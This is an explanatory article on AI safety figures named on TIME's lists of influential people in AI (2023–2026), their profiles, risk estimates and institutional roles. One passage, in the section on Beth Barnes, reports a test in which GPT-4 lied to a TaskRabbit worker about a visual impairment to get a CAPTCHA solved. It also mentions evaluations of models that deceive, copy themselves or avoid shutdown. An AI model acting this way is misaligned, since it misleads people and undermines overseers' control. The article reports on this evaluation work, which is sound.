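# AI safety researchers and advocates on TIME's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI, 2023–2025

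## How TIME picks the list, and the safety figures of 2023

The TIME100 AI is a yearly list of the 100 people whom the editors of TIME, the American news magazine, judge most influential in artificial intelligence. The first edition came out on 7 September 2023, and TIME (2026) published the fourth on 27 August 2026. The list has included chief executives, ministers, musicians and people who work on AI safety, which is research and policy that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. Many of those working on safety worry about existential risk, the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some do technical research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Others advise governments or campaign.

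### Selection

TIME sorts the names into four categories: Leaders, Innovators, Shapers and Thinkers. In 2023 the Leaders were mostly company heads and investors, and the Innovators were artists, writers and founders of firms that apply AI to a particular trade. The Shapers were mainly officials, policy specialists and campaigners, and the Thinkers were mainly researchers. The categories are loose. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was listed as a Shaper, while his fellow founders Dario and Daniela Amodei were listed as Leaders.

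TIME's page for the list, *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023), has 97 entries for 100 people, because three entries are pairs. Each entry has its own profile, a short article or interview. The Daily Tribune, a Philippine newspaper, printed a roster by category that omits only Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. With Huang added, the roster has 25 Leaders, 23 Innovators, 27 Shapers and 25 Thinkers.

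TIME's editors and reporters choose the list by editorial judgment. *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, by the magazine's editor in chief (Jacobs, 2023), is the fullest account of the process. The staff spent months taking recommendations from dozens of sources, then cut hundreds of nominations down to the final group. They interviewed nearly everyone they chose. In its launch press release, TIME (2023) added that it had asked "industry leaders" as well as outside experts for names. Jacobs mentions no vote or score, so nobody outside the magazine can work out why one nominee was chosen and another was not.

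Naina Bajekal, the executive editor who led the work, told Jacobs that the team wanted industry leaders, people outside the companies "grappling with profound ethical questions", and innovators who use AI on social problems. Safety researchers have no category of their own. Most fit the second, along with scholars of bias, labour organisers and others with moral objections to the technology.

TIME chooses people for their influence, and including someone does not imply that it agrees with them. Jacobs called the group "a map of the relationships and power centers" behind AI, and wrote of its members' flaws as well as their insights. The list includes people with opposing views, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, who dismisses the idea that AI might wipe out humanity, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop AI development altogether.

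TIME's publicity was less careful about the distinction. In the press release introducing the list, chief executive Jessica Sibley described the magazine's mission as highlighting people who make the world "a better, more equitable place". Institutions with someone on the list treated it as a prize. The headline of Princeton University's *TIME magazine's TIME100 artificial intelligence list honors six Princetonians* (2023) is typical. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, and his publisher, Hachette Book Group, each have a web biography titled *Eliezer Yudkowsky* that includes the listing among his distinctions.

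### The spring of 2023

TIME compiled the first list just after the months in which fear of AI catastrophe reached front pages and government briefings, and the magazine had a hand in that. Jacobs recounts the sequence. In February TIME put generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, on its cover. In March it ran an essay by Yudkowsky, which led to an exchange about the Biden administration's AI plans in the White House briefing room. The same month brought an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, which more than 30,000 people signed according to the TIME profile that CHAI's *100 Most Influential People in AI* (2023) quotes. (CHAI is the Berkeley research centre of Stuart Russell, one of the signers.)

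In May, hundreds of AI scientists and company heads, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Days later, TIME put online an issue with a cover about whether AI could mean the end of humanity. On 31 May it also published *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, an essay by Hendrycks (2023), the researcher whose organisation had issued the statement. According to TIME's summary, Hendrycks argues that AI systems will gain control over society's key decisions as they become more autonomous.

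So by September TIME was listing Yudkowsky and Dan Hendrycks as influential, a few months after it had given both a large audience. This is somewhat circular, especially for Yudkowsky, whose profile cites his TIME essay and its mention at the White House as signs of his reach. The circularity is limited, though, because Hendrycks's organisation gathered its signatures without TIME's help, and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google that spring was widely reported.

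### Who counts as a safety figure

From here on, a *safety figure* means a listed person whose TIME profile gives work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI as a main reason for the listing. Heads of AI companies are counted separately, whatever they have said about risk, because TIME would have listed them for their companies anyway. This excludes Altman, the Amodeis, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, as well as the company founders Shane Legg, Ilya Sutskever and Clark.

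Hendrycks clearly counts as a safety figure, because his profile concerns the safety organisation he runs, the statement it issued and his predictions of catastrophe. He also advised xAI, Musk's AI company, but the exception for company heads does not apply because he did not run it. Sneha Revanur, who was 18 and led Encode Justice, is harder to classify. Jacobs described the group as a youth movement "organizing for ethical AI", which might include preventing catastrophe or might mean only fair algorithms and limits on surveillance.

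Thirteen people on the 2023 list come into question. The posts are those that TIME gave at the time.

| Person | Category | Post in September 2023 | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Thinkers | Emeritus professor, University of Toronto | Clear |
| Yoshua Bengio | Thinkers | Scientific director, Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | Clear |
| Stuart Russell | Thinkers | Professor, University of California, Berkeley | Clear |
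| Max Tegmark | Thinkers | Co-founder and president, Future of Life Institute | Clear |
| Paul Christiano | Thinkers | Founder, Alignment Research Center | Clear |
| Jan Leike | Thinkers | Superalignment co-lead, OpenAI | Clear |
| Yi Zeng | Thinkers | Professor, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Borderline |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Shapers | Co-founder, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Clear |
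| Dan Hendrycks | Shapers | Executive director, Center for AI Safety | Clear |
| Jess Whittlestone | Shapers | Head of AI policy, Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Clear |
| Ian Hogarth | Shapers | Chair, UK Frontier AI Taskforce | Clear |
| Sneha Revanur | Shapers | Founder and president, Encode Justice | Borderline |
| Tristan Harris | Shapers | Co-founder and executive director, Center for Humane Technology | Borderline |

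That makes ten safety figures, or thirteen with the borderline names. Tegmark, Christiano, Leike, Whittlestone and Hogarth count because of the posts they held. Tegmark's institute organised the March letter, for instance, and OpenAI had set up Leike's team to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. Whittlestone works for a British think tank on extreme risks, and the British government created Hogarth's taskforce to study the dangers of the most capable models.

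Harris is a doubtful case because he made his name as a critic of social media, and his centre deals with the harms of technology in general. Zeng's title doesn't show whether he counts as a safety figure, and TIME named him in its press release among people who work on "AI ethics, bias and safety", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any critic. A looser rule would also include Paul Scharre, who writes on military uses of AI, and Elham Tabassi, who worked on AI at NIST, the American standards agency. Both deal with serious risks, but their main concern is not loss of control, as it is for most of the ten.

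All thirteen are Thinkers or Shapers. In 2023, then, safety work by itself got nobody into the Leaders, the category that TIME prints first.

### How the profiles presented the risk

Hinton, then 76, had spent his career building AI systems modelled on the brain. In its profile, TIME (2023) reported that he had always assumed the brain was better than these systems and that AI would improve by becoming more like it. In February 2023 he concluded that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain but had not yet reached the same size. TIME wrote that, at the current rate of growth, AI systems could have 100 trillion connections in under five years, roughly as many as the human brain. Hinton left Google in May so that he could speak freely.

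TIME chose a very blunt claim about the risk. "This stuff will get smarter than us and take over," Hinton told the magazine, and he advised anyone who wondered how that would feel to ask a chicken. He gave no probability. The growth in connections is a reason to expect machines to become more intelligent than people, but it doesn't explain why a more intelligent machine would take control. Neither does the chicken analogy, which only illustrates what being on the losing side would be like.

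Hinton has since won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and is chief scientific advisor to the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto (Vector Institute, *Geoffrey Hinton*). He has come to worry more about the character of the machines. In an interview with Fortune (2026), he complained that the whole industry was pursuing more intelligence and hardly asking what kind of beings it was making. He said someone with stock options would just build a huge computer, whereas someone who cared about humanity's future would try many different approaches in the hope of developing "better beings".

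Bengio's profile is similar, but he comes across as more distressed. He and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and according to TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* they reached their conclusions independently. ChatGPT gave Bengio a "visceral" shock, and he needed the winter and much of the spring to adjust. He compared himself to someone who thinks he has acted well all his life and then learns that he has been building a bomb. Both men estimated in 2023 that AI that outperforms people at every task was 5 to 20 years away.

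That range is a forecast of ability, not of danger. Bengio gave TIME no figure for the danger, but he aimed to cut the probability of bad outcomes by a factor of ten, since nobody may be able to bring it to zero. TIME, which quoted only Bengio, reported his view that AI could one day overpower humanity but did not explain how. The one concrete threat it described was election interference, a much smaller danger that he thought possible by the next American election.

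Bengio told the magazine that he meant to shift his work towards technical safety research, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit for that purpose. He has also taken on public duties, including a seat on a United Nations scientific advisory board and the chair of an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, both listed in *Main titles and distinctions* on his website. TIME named him twice more in 2024, in April on its general list of influential people (TIME, 2024) and in September on the AI list, for which Pillay (2024) profiled him in *Yoshua Bengio*.

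Eliezer Yudkowsky, who never attended high school or college, helped found the field of alignment and in 2000 started what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* reports that in April 2022 he put humanity's chance of survival at 0%. By the time of the profile he was slightly more hopeful, and saw a 99% chance that AI wipes everyone out. A MIRI spokesperson said the institute does not match its employees' retirement savings because AI will disrupt the future too much for ordinary retirement planning to make sense.

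TIME gave Yudkowsky's proposed remedies almost as much room as the 99% figure. It repeated his call, from the March essay, for a total halt to development and for international agreements under which governments could "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky has spent more than two decades writing out reasons why a powerful AI system would probably kill people, but the profile included none of them, which makes the 99% figure look more like a reflection of his temperament than a conclusion. TIME also quoted no critics, although it called him "controversial". He remains at MIRI, and in 2025 he and his colleague Nate Soares set out the case for a general audience in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

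Hendrycks comes across as the best reasoner, because TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* reports both a number and the steps that lead to it. Competition leads companies to spend less time making their systems safe, and he told TIME that "competitive pressures are the largest risk factor". He thinks competition between states will matter more. As AI becomes more powerful, he expects armed forces to see its value and, without strong international coordination, to start an arms race. He predicted that such a race would have an 80% chance of ending in a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity.

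Hendrycks's 80% is the chance of catastrophe if an arms race happens, while Yudkowsky's 99% is unconditional, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If *p* is the chance of an arms race and *r* the chance of catastrophe without one, Hendrycks's overall risk is 0.8*p* + *r*(1 − *p*). With even odds of a race and no danger otherwise, that comes to 40%. TIME gave neither *p* nor *r*, so his overall estimate is unknown. On Hendrycks's account, a treaty that prevented the race would remove much of the danger, even if companies went on building AI.

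The profile includes no outside critic, but it does report a fact that is awkward for Hendrycks. The newsletter he edits had warned that a new AI company under Musk would increase competition, and he then became safety adviser to that company, xAI. He told TIME that the warning still stood, but that xAI was likely to become a leading company anyway and he would rather be there advising it. He took a salary of $1 a year and no equity. He still had the role on those terms in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a contributor's page for a conference on AI in Singapore. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* lists him as executive director of the Center for AI Safety as well.

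Christiano is a technical researcher. He formerly ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, where he led the research on a method that trains AI systems from people's judgements of their behaviour, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* describes his role after the 2023 list as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and advises on their risks. His job was to design and run these tests, focusing on abilities relevant to national security.

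Christiano has since returned to the Alignment Research Center as executive director and is a technical advisor at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government institute's successor, according to MATS's *Paul Christiano*. He was a technical advisor and board member at METR, a testing organisation that began as the Alignment Research Center's ARC Evals project, but he is no longer affiliated with it.

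### The other critics on the list

The 2023 list also included AI ethics researchers, who study harms that AI already causes, such as bias, surveillance and exploited labour. Joy Buolamwini was listed as a Shaper, and seven others were Thinkers: Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell, Kate Crawford, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Abeba Birhane and Rumman Chowdhury. The Thinkers also included seven safety figures, counting Zeng. TIME's press release grouped the ethics researchers and safety figures together, naming Tegmark and Bengio in the same sentence as Bender and Gebru, who reject much of what the safety figures say about extinction.

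The list also included outright sceptics of existential risk. Andreessen was among the Leaders, and the Thinkers included Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, so TIME listed all three laureates in the same category in the same year, two of them for warnings that the third thinks mistaken. TIME showed the disagreement mainly through its choice of names. Someone who read the whole issue would come across it, but someone who read only the profile of Bengio or Yudkowsky would not find an opponent's reply.

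## Safety figures on the 2024 and 2025 lists

TIME published its second list on 5 September 2024. According to the editor's letter, 91 of the people on it had not appeared the year before (TIME, 2024). The editors had interviewed their sources and consulted members of the 2023 list to find "the best new additions". Because they were looking for new people, someone may be missing from the 2024 list only because they were on the 2023 list.

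Absence from a list is weak evidence that someone had lost influence. TIME left Geoffrey Hinton off its list in September 2024, a month before he won his Nobel Prize. Paul Christiano dropped off the list while he was working at the US AI Safety Institute, whose director TIME included.

TIME kept two of the ten clear safety figures of 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Jan Leike. Only nine of the 100 people from 2023 returned, so about one would be expected in a group of ten. A difference of one person is too small to show that safety figures were more likely to return. None of the eight AI ethics researchers of 2023 came back, and neither did the four sceptics of existential risk, Andreessen, LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor.

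### The safety figures of 2024

The categories and posts below are those on TIME's roster for 2024.

| Person | Category | Post in September 2024 | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Thinkers | Founder and scientific director, Mila – Quebec AI Institute | Clear |
| Jan Leike | Thinkers | Alignment science co-lead, Anthropic | Clear |
| Helen Toner | Thinkers | Former OpenAI board member | Clear |
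| Beth Barnes | Thinkers | Founder and head of research, METR | Clear |
| Geoffrey Irving | Thinkers | Research director, UK AI Safety Institute | Clear |
| Katja Grace | Thinkers | Co-founder and lead researcher, AI Impacts | Clear |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Thinkers | Former governance researcher, OpenAI | Clear |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Shapers | Director, US AI Safety Institute | Clear |
| Jade Leung | Shapers | Chief technology officer, UK AI Safety Institute | Clear |
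| Matt Clifford | Shapers | External advisory board vice-chair, UK AI Safety Institute | Clear |
| Scott Wiener | Shapers | California state senator | Clear |
| Amanda Askell | Thinkers | Member of technical staff, Anthropic | Borderline |
| Cari Tuna | Leaders | President, Open Philanthropy | Borderline |
| Chris Olah | Thinkers | Co-founder, Anthropic | Counted apart, as a founder |

That makes eleven safety figures, up from ten in 2023. With the borderline names included, the total is thirteen, the same as in 2023, though most of the people are different.

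Olah is the hardest to classify. He studies what happens inside AI models when they produce an answer, which most people in the field would call safety research. But the 2023 count leaves out Jack Clark, his fellow Anthropic founder, so including Olah would inflate the 2024 count by comparison. Askell is a philosopher who works on the character and values of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Her work is alignment in the broad sense, but it also improves the product.

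Tuna's foundation is a major funder of AI safety research, and it also gives to causes such as global health. If she counts as a safety figure, she is the first whom TIME placed among the Leaders. Her listing posed a conflict of interest, which TIME disclosed at the foot of the roster. Two of its reporters, Harry Booth and Tharin Pillay, had joined the magazine through a fellowship for young journalists that Open Philanthropy mainly funded. Booth wrote Leike's profile that year, and Pillay wrote Kelly's and Bengio's. TIME said it is editorially independent of the foundation, and it credited Tuna's profile to "TIME Staff" rather than to either reporter (TIME, 2024).

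Andrew Yao, a Chinese computer scientist who had called for an international body to regulate AI, would qualify under a looser rule. Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei were on the list too, but they belong with the company heads.

The posts changed much more than the total. This table sorts the clear cases by the post that TIME gave.

| Type of post | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| University or academic institute | 3 (Hinton, Bengio, Russell) | 1 (Bengio) |
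| Nonprofit | 5 (Tegmark, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Hendrycks, Whittlestone) | 2 (Barnes, Grace) |
| Company | 1 (Leike) | 1 (Leike) |
| Government | 1 (Hogarth) | 5 (Irving, Kelly, Leung, Clifford, Wiener) |
| Former post at OpenAI | 0 | 2 (Toner, Kokotajlo) |

Four of the five government posts were at safety institutes that did not exist when TIME made its first list. Britain and the United States announced them in November 2023, at the first AI Safety Summit. The British institute grew out of the taskforce that Ian Hogarth had chaired. According to TIME's profile of Matt Clifford, he led the negotiations at the summit, where 29 nations signed a declaration and nine companies agreed to let government institutes test their models before release. When TIME profiled him, he was working on a British plan to use AI for economic growth.

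The 2024 list included no one from the organisations behind the public warnings of 2023: Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, Yudkowsky's MIRI and Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety. At least five of the eleven safety figures on the 2024 list had worked at OpenAI or sat on its board (Leike, Toner, Barnes, Irving and Kokotajlo), compared with two of the ten in 2023.

### How large the risk is: Grace's survey

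Katja Grace surveys AI researchers about what they expect from AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Its questions covered when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks and how much respondents worried about 11 bad outcomes over the next 30 years, including rulers using AI to control their populations.

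TIME's *Katja Grace* reports that a majority of survey respondents put the chance of human extinction, or something similarly severe, at 5% or more. The median answer was therefore at least 5%, which is compatible with nearly all of them thinking extinction unlikely. Even so, 5% is very high for an outcome of that kind, and the respondents were people who build the technology. TIME's 2023 profiles had quoted much higher estimates from individual campaigners, so the survey gave readers something to compare them with.

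TIME was less careful with the rest. It first said that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise safety research, then reported a wide range of views on almost every question. It also gave 2027 as the date by which respondents saw a 10% chance of machines outperforming people at almost every task, but left out the date for a 50% chance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* put that date at 2047, 13 years earlier than the previous survey had. A reader who sees only 2027 will think the researchers expected such machines much sooner than they did.

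The only remedies mentioned in the profile are more safety research and better information. Grace told TIME that she doesn't enjoy running the survey, but that without it people would be more wrong about what researchers think. She said that anyone who goes by the five loudest researchers on Twitter gets a different picture.

### Testing by governments and nonprofits

In TIME's *Geoffrey Irving* (2024), Irving called alignment a solvable problem but worried that scientists might build extremely powerful systems before they know how to control them. Over eight years in industry, including time at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, he had watched AI's abilities advance much faster than alignment research. Commercial pressure makes it hard for companies to put safety first even when they want to. "In the absence of sufficient progress," he said, "I need to work on coordination instead."

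So Irving joined the UK AI Safety Institute. It and other testers had found only limited risks by then, but he was preparing for tests that find serious ones. The institute might then gather strong evidence on whether a company's safeguards work and recommend how to release the model. It could not enforce its recommendations, because companies gave it access voluntarily, though TIME noted that the new government could turn it into something more like a regulator. Irving thought pressure had made many companies cooperate so far. But if he was right that competition stops companies from putting safety first, their cooperation may not last, because they have most reason to end it when a test threatens a valuable product.

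Elizabeth Kelly described a wider set of risks, telling Pillay (2024), in *Elizabeth Kelly*, that her institute took "a really broad view of AI safety", from privacy and faked content to national security and public safety. She mentioned neither extinction nor loss of control. Kelly counts as a safety figure because her institute tested the most capable models for dangerous abilities, though she might seem borderline from her words alone. NIST's *TIME Recognizes Elizabeth Kelly as one of the 100 most influential people* also credits her with helping to draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

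Kelly's remedy was research, testing and guidance, along with joint exercises with Britain and a network of similar institutes abroad. She saw no conflict between safety and innovation, since people adopt technology they trust. Pillay pressed her on money, politics, and reports of mould and leaks in the offices of NIST, the institute's parent agency. Kelly said she had what she needed, but that senators from both parties had told her the institute's $10 million should have been $100 million. Asked about a second Trump presidency, she called the science of AI safety "a fundamentally bipartisan issue". In 2025 the Trump administration kept the institute but dropped "safety" from its name, calling it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

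Beth Barnes does similar testing outside government. She left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, which checks whether models can deceive people, copy themselves or avoid being shut down. TIME's *Beth Barnes* opens with a test in which GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and told the worker it had a visual impairment. TIME presented this as evidence that the model can "purposely deceive people", but added two paragraphs later that researchers had given it a hint on how to get past the puzzle. The test showed that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie, but it was weaker evidence that the model would plan such a scheme by itself.

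Barnes feared that AI would improve faster than anyone's ability to test it. In 2023 she had worked with Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a promise to pause development past certain thresholds until the matching tests and safeguards are in place. Other companies adopted similar policies. Companies can change these policies, however, and Barnes told TIME that "eventually, we'll need regulation".

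### Regulation: Toner and Wiener

Helen Toner had reached the same conclusion as a member of OpenAI's board. Perrigo (2024), in *Helen Toner*, recounts how she and three other board members voted in November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman soon returned, and Toner lost her seat. The episode made her far better known, and TIME reported that more senior officials had sought her advice in 2024 than in any earlier year. In the Economist, she and Tasha McCauley, another former board member, argued that self-regulation without outside oversight "will end up unenforceable", especially under the pressure of huge profits.

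Scott Wiener tried to supply the oversight with his bill, SB 1047, which would have applied to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. They would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them over serious harm. His office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* lists the harms as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, automated crime, and the development of chemical, nuclear or biological weapons. Most of these are harms that people might cause with AI, whereas Irving was mainly worried about systems that nobody can control.

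In *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, Brice (2024) reports opponents' argument that the bill would stifle innovation. In Semafor's *California leads in US efforts to rein in AI*, an interviewer asked Wiener why a law was needed when companies already restrict their models for fear of lawsuits. Wiener replied that nobody outside the companies knows exactly what they are doing, and that some take safety less seriously than others. This only partly answers the objection, because a company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to be careful whether or not outsiders can watch it. But that fear is a poor safeguard against disasters so large that no company could pay for the damage.

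When TIME listed Wiener, the state senate had just passed his bill by 29 votes to 9 and the governor had yet to decide on it. The governor vetoed it on 29 September, 24 days after the list came out. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in overseeing massive corporations. A narrower bill of his, SB 53, became law a year later.

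### The 2025 list

The third list appeared in August 2025. In the editor's letter, TIME (2025) reported that only 16 of the people on it had been on an earlier list. The letter was mostly about the competition for researchers and the money flowing into AI, but TIME also noted that more people were warning about the technology, including Bengio, Pope Leo XIV and the French minister Clara Chappaz.

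| Person | Role in 2025 | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Researcher, founder of LawZero | Clear |
| Stuart Russell | Co-founder, International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | Clear |
| Heidy Khlaaf | Chief AI scientist, AI Now Institute | Borderline |
| Clara Chappaz | French minister | Borderline |
| Joanne Jang | Head of model behavior, OpenAI | Borderline |
| Pope Leo XIV | Head of the Catholic Church | Not counted |

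AI Now Institute's *AI Now Chief AI Scientist Dr. Heidy Khlaaf Included on TIME 100* (2025) reports the listing of Khlaaf, an engineer who specialises in systems whose failure can kill people. Her institute mostly studies the power of technology companies, so she falls between the safety figures and the ethics researchers. Jang's case resembles Askell's. The Pope's warnings have centred on human dignity and labour, which puts him closer to the ethics researchers.

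The 2025 count of two clear safety figures is a minimum, because TIME singled out both men in its letter or press release and the other Shapers and Thinkers may include more. The count therefore can't show a fall from the eleven of 2024. The Leaders and Innovators, about half the list, are easier to judge. On TIME (2025)'s page, nobody in either category has a post in the kind of safety work the rule covers. The closest is Navrina Singh, whose company Credo AI sells software for governing AI. Comparing the lists by employer doesn't help much either, because Bengio and Russell are both professors who have founded nonprofits and would fit either row.

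The first two lists named 191 different people, and 16 of them, or about 8%, returned in 2025. Nineteen of the 191 were clearly safety figures. At that rate, one or two of them would be expected to return, and at least two did. Company heads fared much better. Altman, Musk, Huang, Zuckerberg, Dario Amodei, Masayoshi Son, C.C. Wei and Steve Huffman make up half of the 16. TIME's preference for new names seems weaker for people who run very large companies, since leaving out the head of Nvidia or OpenAI would look odd in any year.

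Bengio appears to be the only safety figure on all three lists. Leike was the only other one on both the 2023 and 2024 lists, and MATS's *Jan Leike* mentions only those two listings.

### Two people listed twice

When TIME first listed Leike, he co-led OpenAI's superalignment team with Sutskever. OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to the problem the team was working on. Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune (2024) quoted his statement that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his disagreements with the leadership had reached "a breaking point". He also wrote that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed.

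TIME's *Jan Leike* (2024) includes Altman's response. In May Altman thanked Leike and promised to do more, and in August he said OpenAI would give at least 20% of its computing power to "safety efforts across the entire company". The earlier 20% pledge was for controlling AI that is smarter than people, whereas this one could cover almost any safety work, including filters for today's chatbots. TIME printed the two pledges a few lines apart without pointing out the difference.

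Fortune (2024) described Leike's new job at Anthropic as almost identical to his old one at OpenAI. It reported that his team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. Scalable oversight means finding ways for people to give useful feedback on tasks too complex for them to check unaided. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. Leike told TIME that smaller, trusted models would increasingly align larger ones, and that he felt "in a race against time" but was optimistic. The plan depends on the smaller models being trustworthy, and the profile doesn't explain how anyone would establish that. TIME disclosed that it had a licensing deal with OpenAI, and that Salesforce, the company of its owner Marc Benioff, had invested in Anthropic.

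In 2023 TIME listed Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor, as a Thinker. In 2025 it listed him first among its Shapers, identifying him by his post at the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. TIME (2025) also announced an in-depth interview with him alongside the list. He was still at Berkeley, so the change of category reflects his work as an organiser.

The editor's letter cited Russell mainly on spending. He estimated that planned spending on AI could be 25 times the cost of the Manhattan Project, after adjusting for inflation. The project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or very roughly $30 billion today, which puts Russell's figure at around $750 billion. TIME included the estimate in a passage on economic growth rather than as a warning, and wrote that it was too soon to tell whether the spending was for better or worse.

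### The 2026 list

In *How We Chose the 2026 TIME100 AI*, Jacobs (2026) again promised "the best new additions", but Barnes returned to the list (TIME, *Beth Barnes*, 2026). None of the safety figures from the 2023 to 2025 lists is among the 2026 Leaders or Innovators, so Barnes must be a Shaper or a Thinker. TIME now ranks Kelly's former post higher. It placed Kelly among the Shapers in 2024, but its 2026 list page places Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and acting head of CAISI, among the Leaders.

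## Heads of AI companies and how TIME presented their warnings

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. They ran three of the leading frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general AI models. On TIME's page for the 2023 list, their entries come first in the Leaders category, ahead of the heads of Baidu and Nvidia. TIME listed Hinton and Bengio, who had also signed the statement, as Thinkers.

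TIME listed the three mainly for what they were building. It made this clearer in December 2025, when it named "the Architects of AI" its Person of the Year. According to Fortune's *Time names the Architects of AI as its 2025 Person of the Year* (2025), TIME chose the "individuals who imagined, designed, and built AI" over the technology itself, and honoured them for "wowing and worrying humanity". Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta appeared on one of the covers.

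It is odd to build a technology that you think might kill everyone. The usual defence is that others will build it anyway, so it is better to have careful people in front. Critics usually suspect that the warnings serve the company, by making its product sound powerful and by inviting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A chief executive's warning fits both explanations equally well, and both may be true of the same person. The company's actions are better evidence, especially when caution costs it money, so a profile that quotes a warning is much more useful if it also covers what the company does.

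### Sam Altman

In the letter introducing the first list, Jacobs (2023) called Altman "perhaps the most powerful person in AI today". He also quoted Altman telling TIME's former editor, for a June cover story, that he was "very optimistic, and prepared for things to go super wrong at any point". Altman didn't say what might go wrong or how likely it was.

TIME's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Is Pushing Past Doubts on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes Altman as known for "talking up the risks of AI" but most animated when discussing its possibilities, such as a device like the holodeck in Star Trek.

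Altman also called for regulation, telling a Senate hearing that it was necessary and that he feared the industry could harm the world (Fortune, 2023). He told New York Magazine that he had "so much sympathy" for the idea that something like OpenAI should be a government project. But in June 2023 TIME correspondent Billy Perrigo revealed in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that the company was pressing European officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk. So before TIME published its first list, it had direct evidence that OpenAI's lobbying differed from Altman's public position.

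Altman's standing kept rising. In December 2023, TIME named him CEO of the Year, only weeks after OpenAI's board had fired and then reinstated him. Bajekal (2023), who had led the work on the first AI list, called him the "leading prophet of a technological revolution" in *CEO of the Year 2023*.

The tone had changed by the second list. TIME's *Sam Altman* (2024) quotes no warning from Altman about catastrophe. The closest it comes is a summary of his Washington Post essay, which argued that democracies must improve their cybersecurity, invest in AI hardware and work with China on global norms to succeed against authoritarian states. Most of the profile is about whether people should trust him. TIME wrote that his claim to be developing AI for the good of humanity had come under greater scrutiny since OpenAI's board fired him for alleged dishonesty. It cited his private stakes in companies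 that do business with OpenAI, the departure of several senior safety researchers, and non-disclosure agreements that led whistleblowers to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate.

TIME also reported points in Altman's defence. Altman had denied knowing of a clause that could cost departing employees their equity if they criticised the company. The new chair of the board said Altman had disclosed his investments, and OpenAI had set up a safety committee. However, TIME omitted that OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, Scott Wiener's safety bill in California, two weeks before the list came out. That opposition would have been a more direct test of Altman's calls for regulation than his investments were.

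TIME listed Sam Altman as a Leader again in 2025. That May, he had told the Senate that requiring government approval before releasing powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead in the technology. In 2023, he had proposed to the Senate that an agency license the most capable models.

### Dario and Daniela Amodei

The Amodei siblings made safety Anthropic's reason for existing. Henshall, Perrigo and colleagues (2023) wrote in TIME that the two believe their approach is safer and more responsible than that of other frontier companies, and that Anthropic's leaders were "notably less outspoken than other AI luminaries" about AI's potential benefits. That changed in October 2024, when Dario Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on how much good AI might do.

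All seven of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. TIME (2023) described the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei as "diplomatic" about why they had left, and reported only that they suggested a different vision of safety. Dario Amodei hoped Anthropic's existence would cause "other organizations to become more like us", which he called part of the company's "theory of change".

Fortune's *Dario and Daniela Amodei* reports more bluntly that the two left OpenAI because they feared its partnership with Microsoft would compromise safety, and that Anthropic then raised $8 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google. The terms of those deals may protect Anthropic's independence better than OpenAI's deal protected its own, but Anthropic still depends on technology giants, as OpenAI did.

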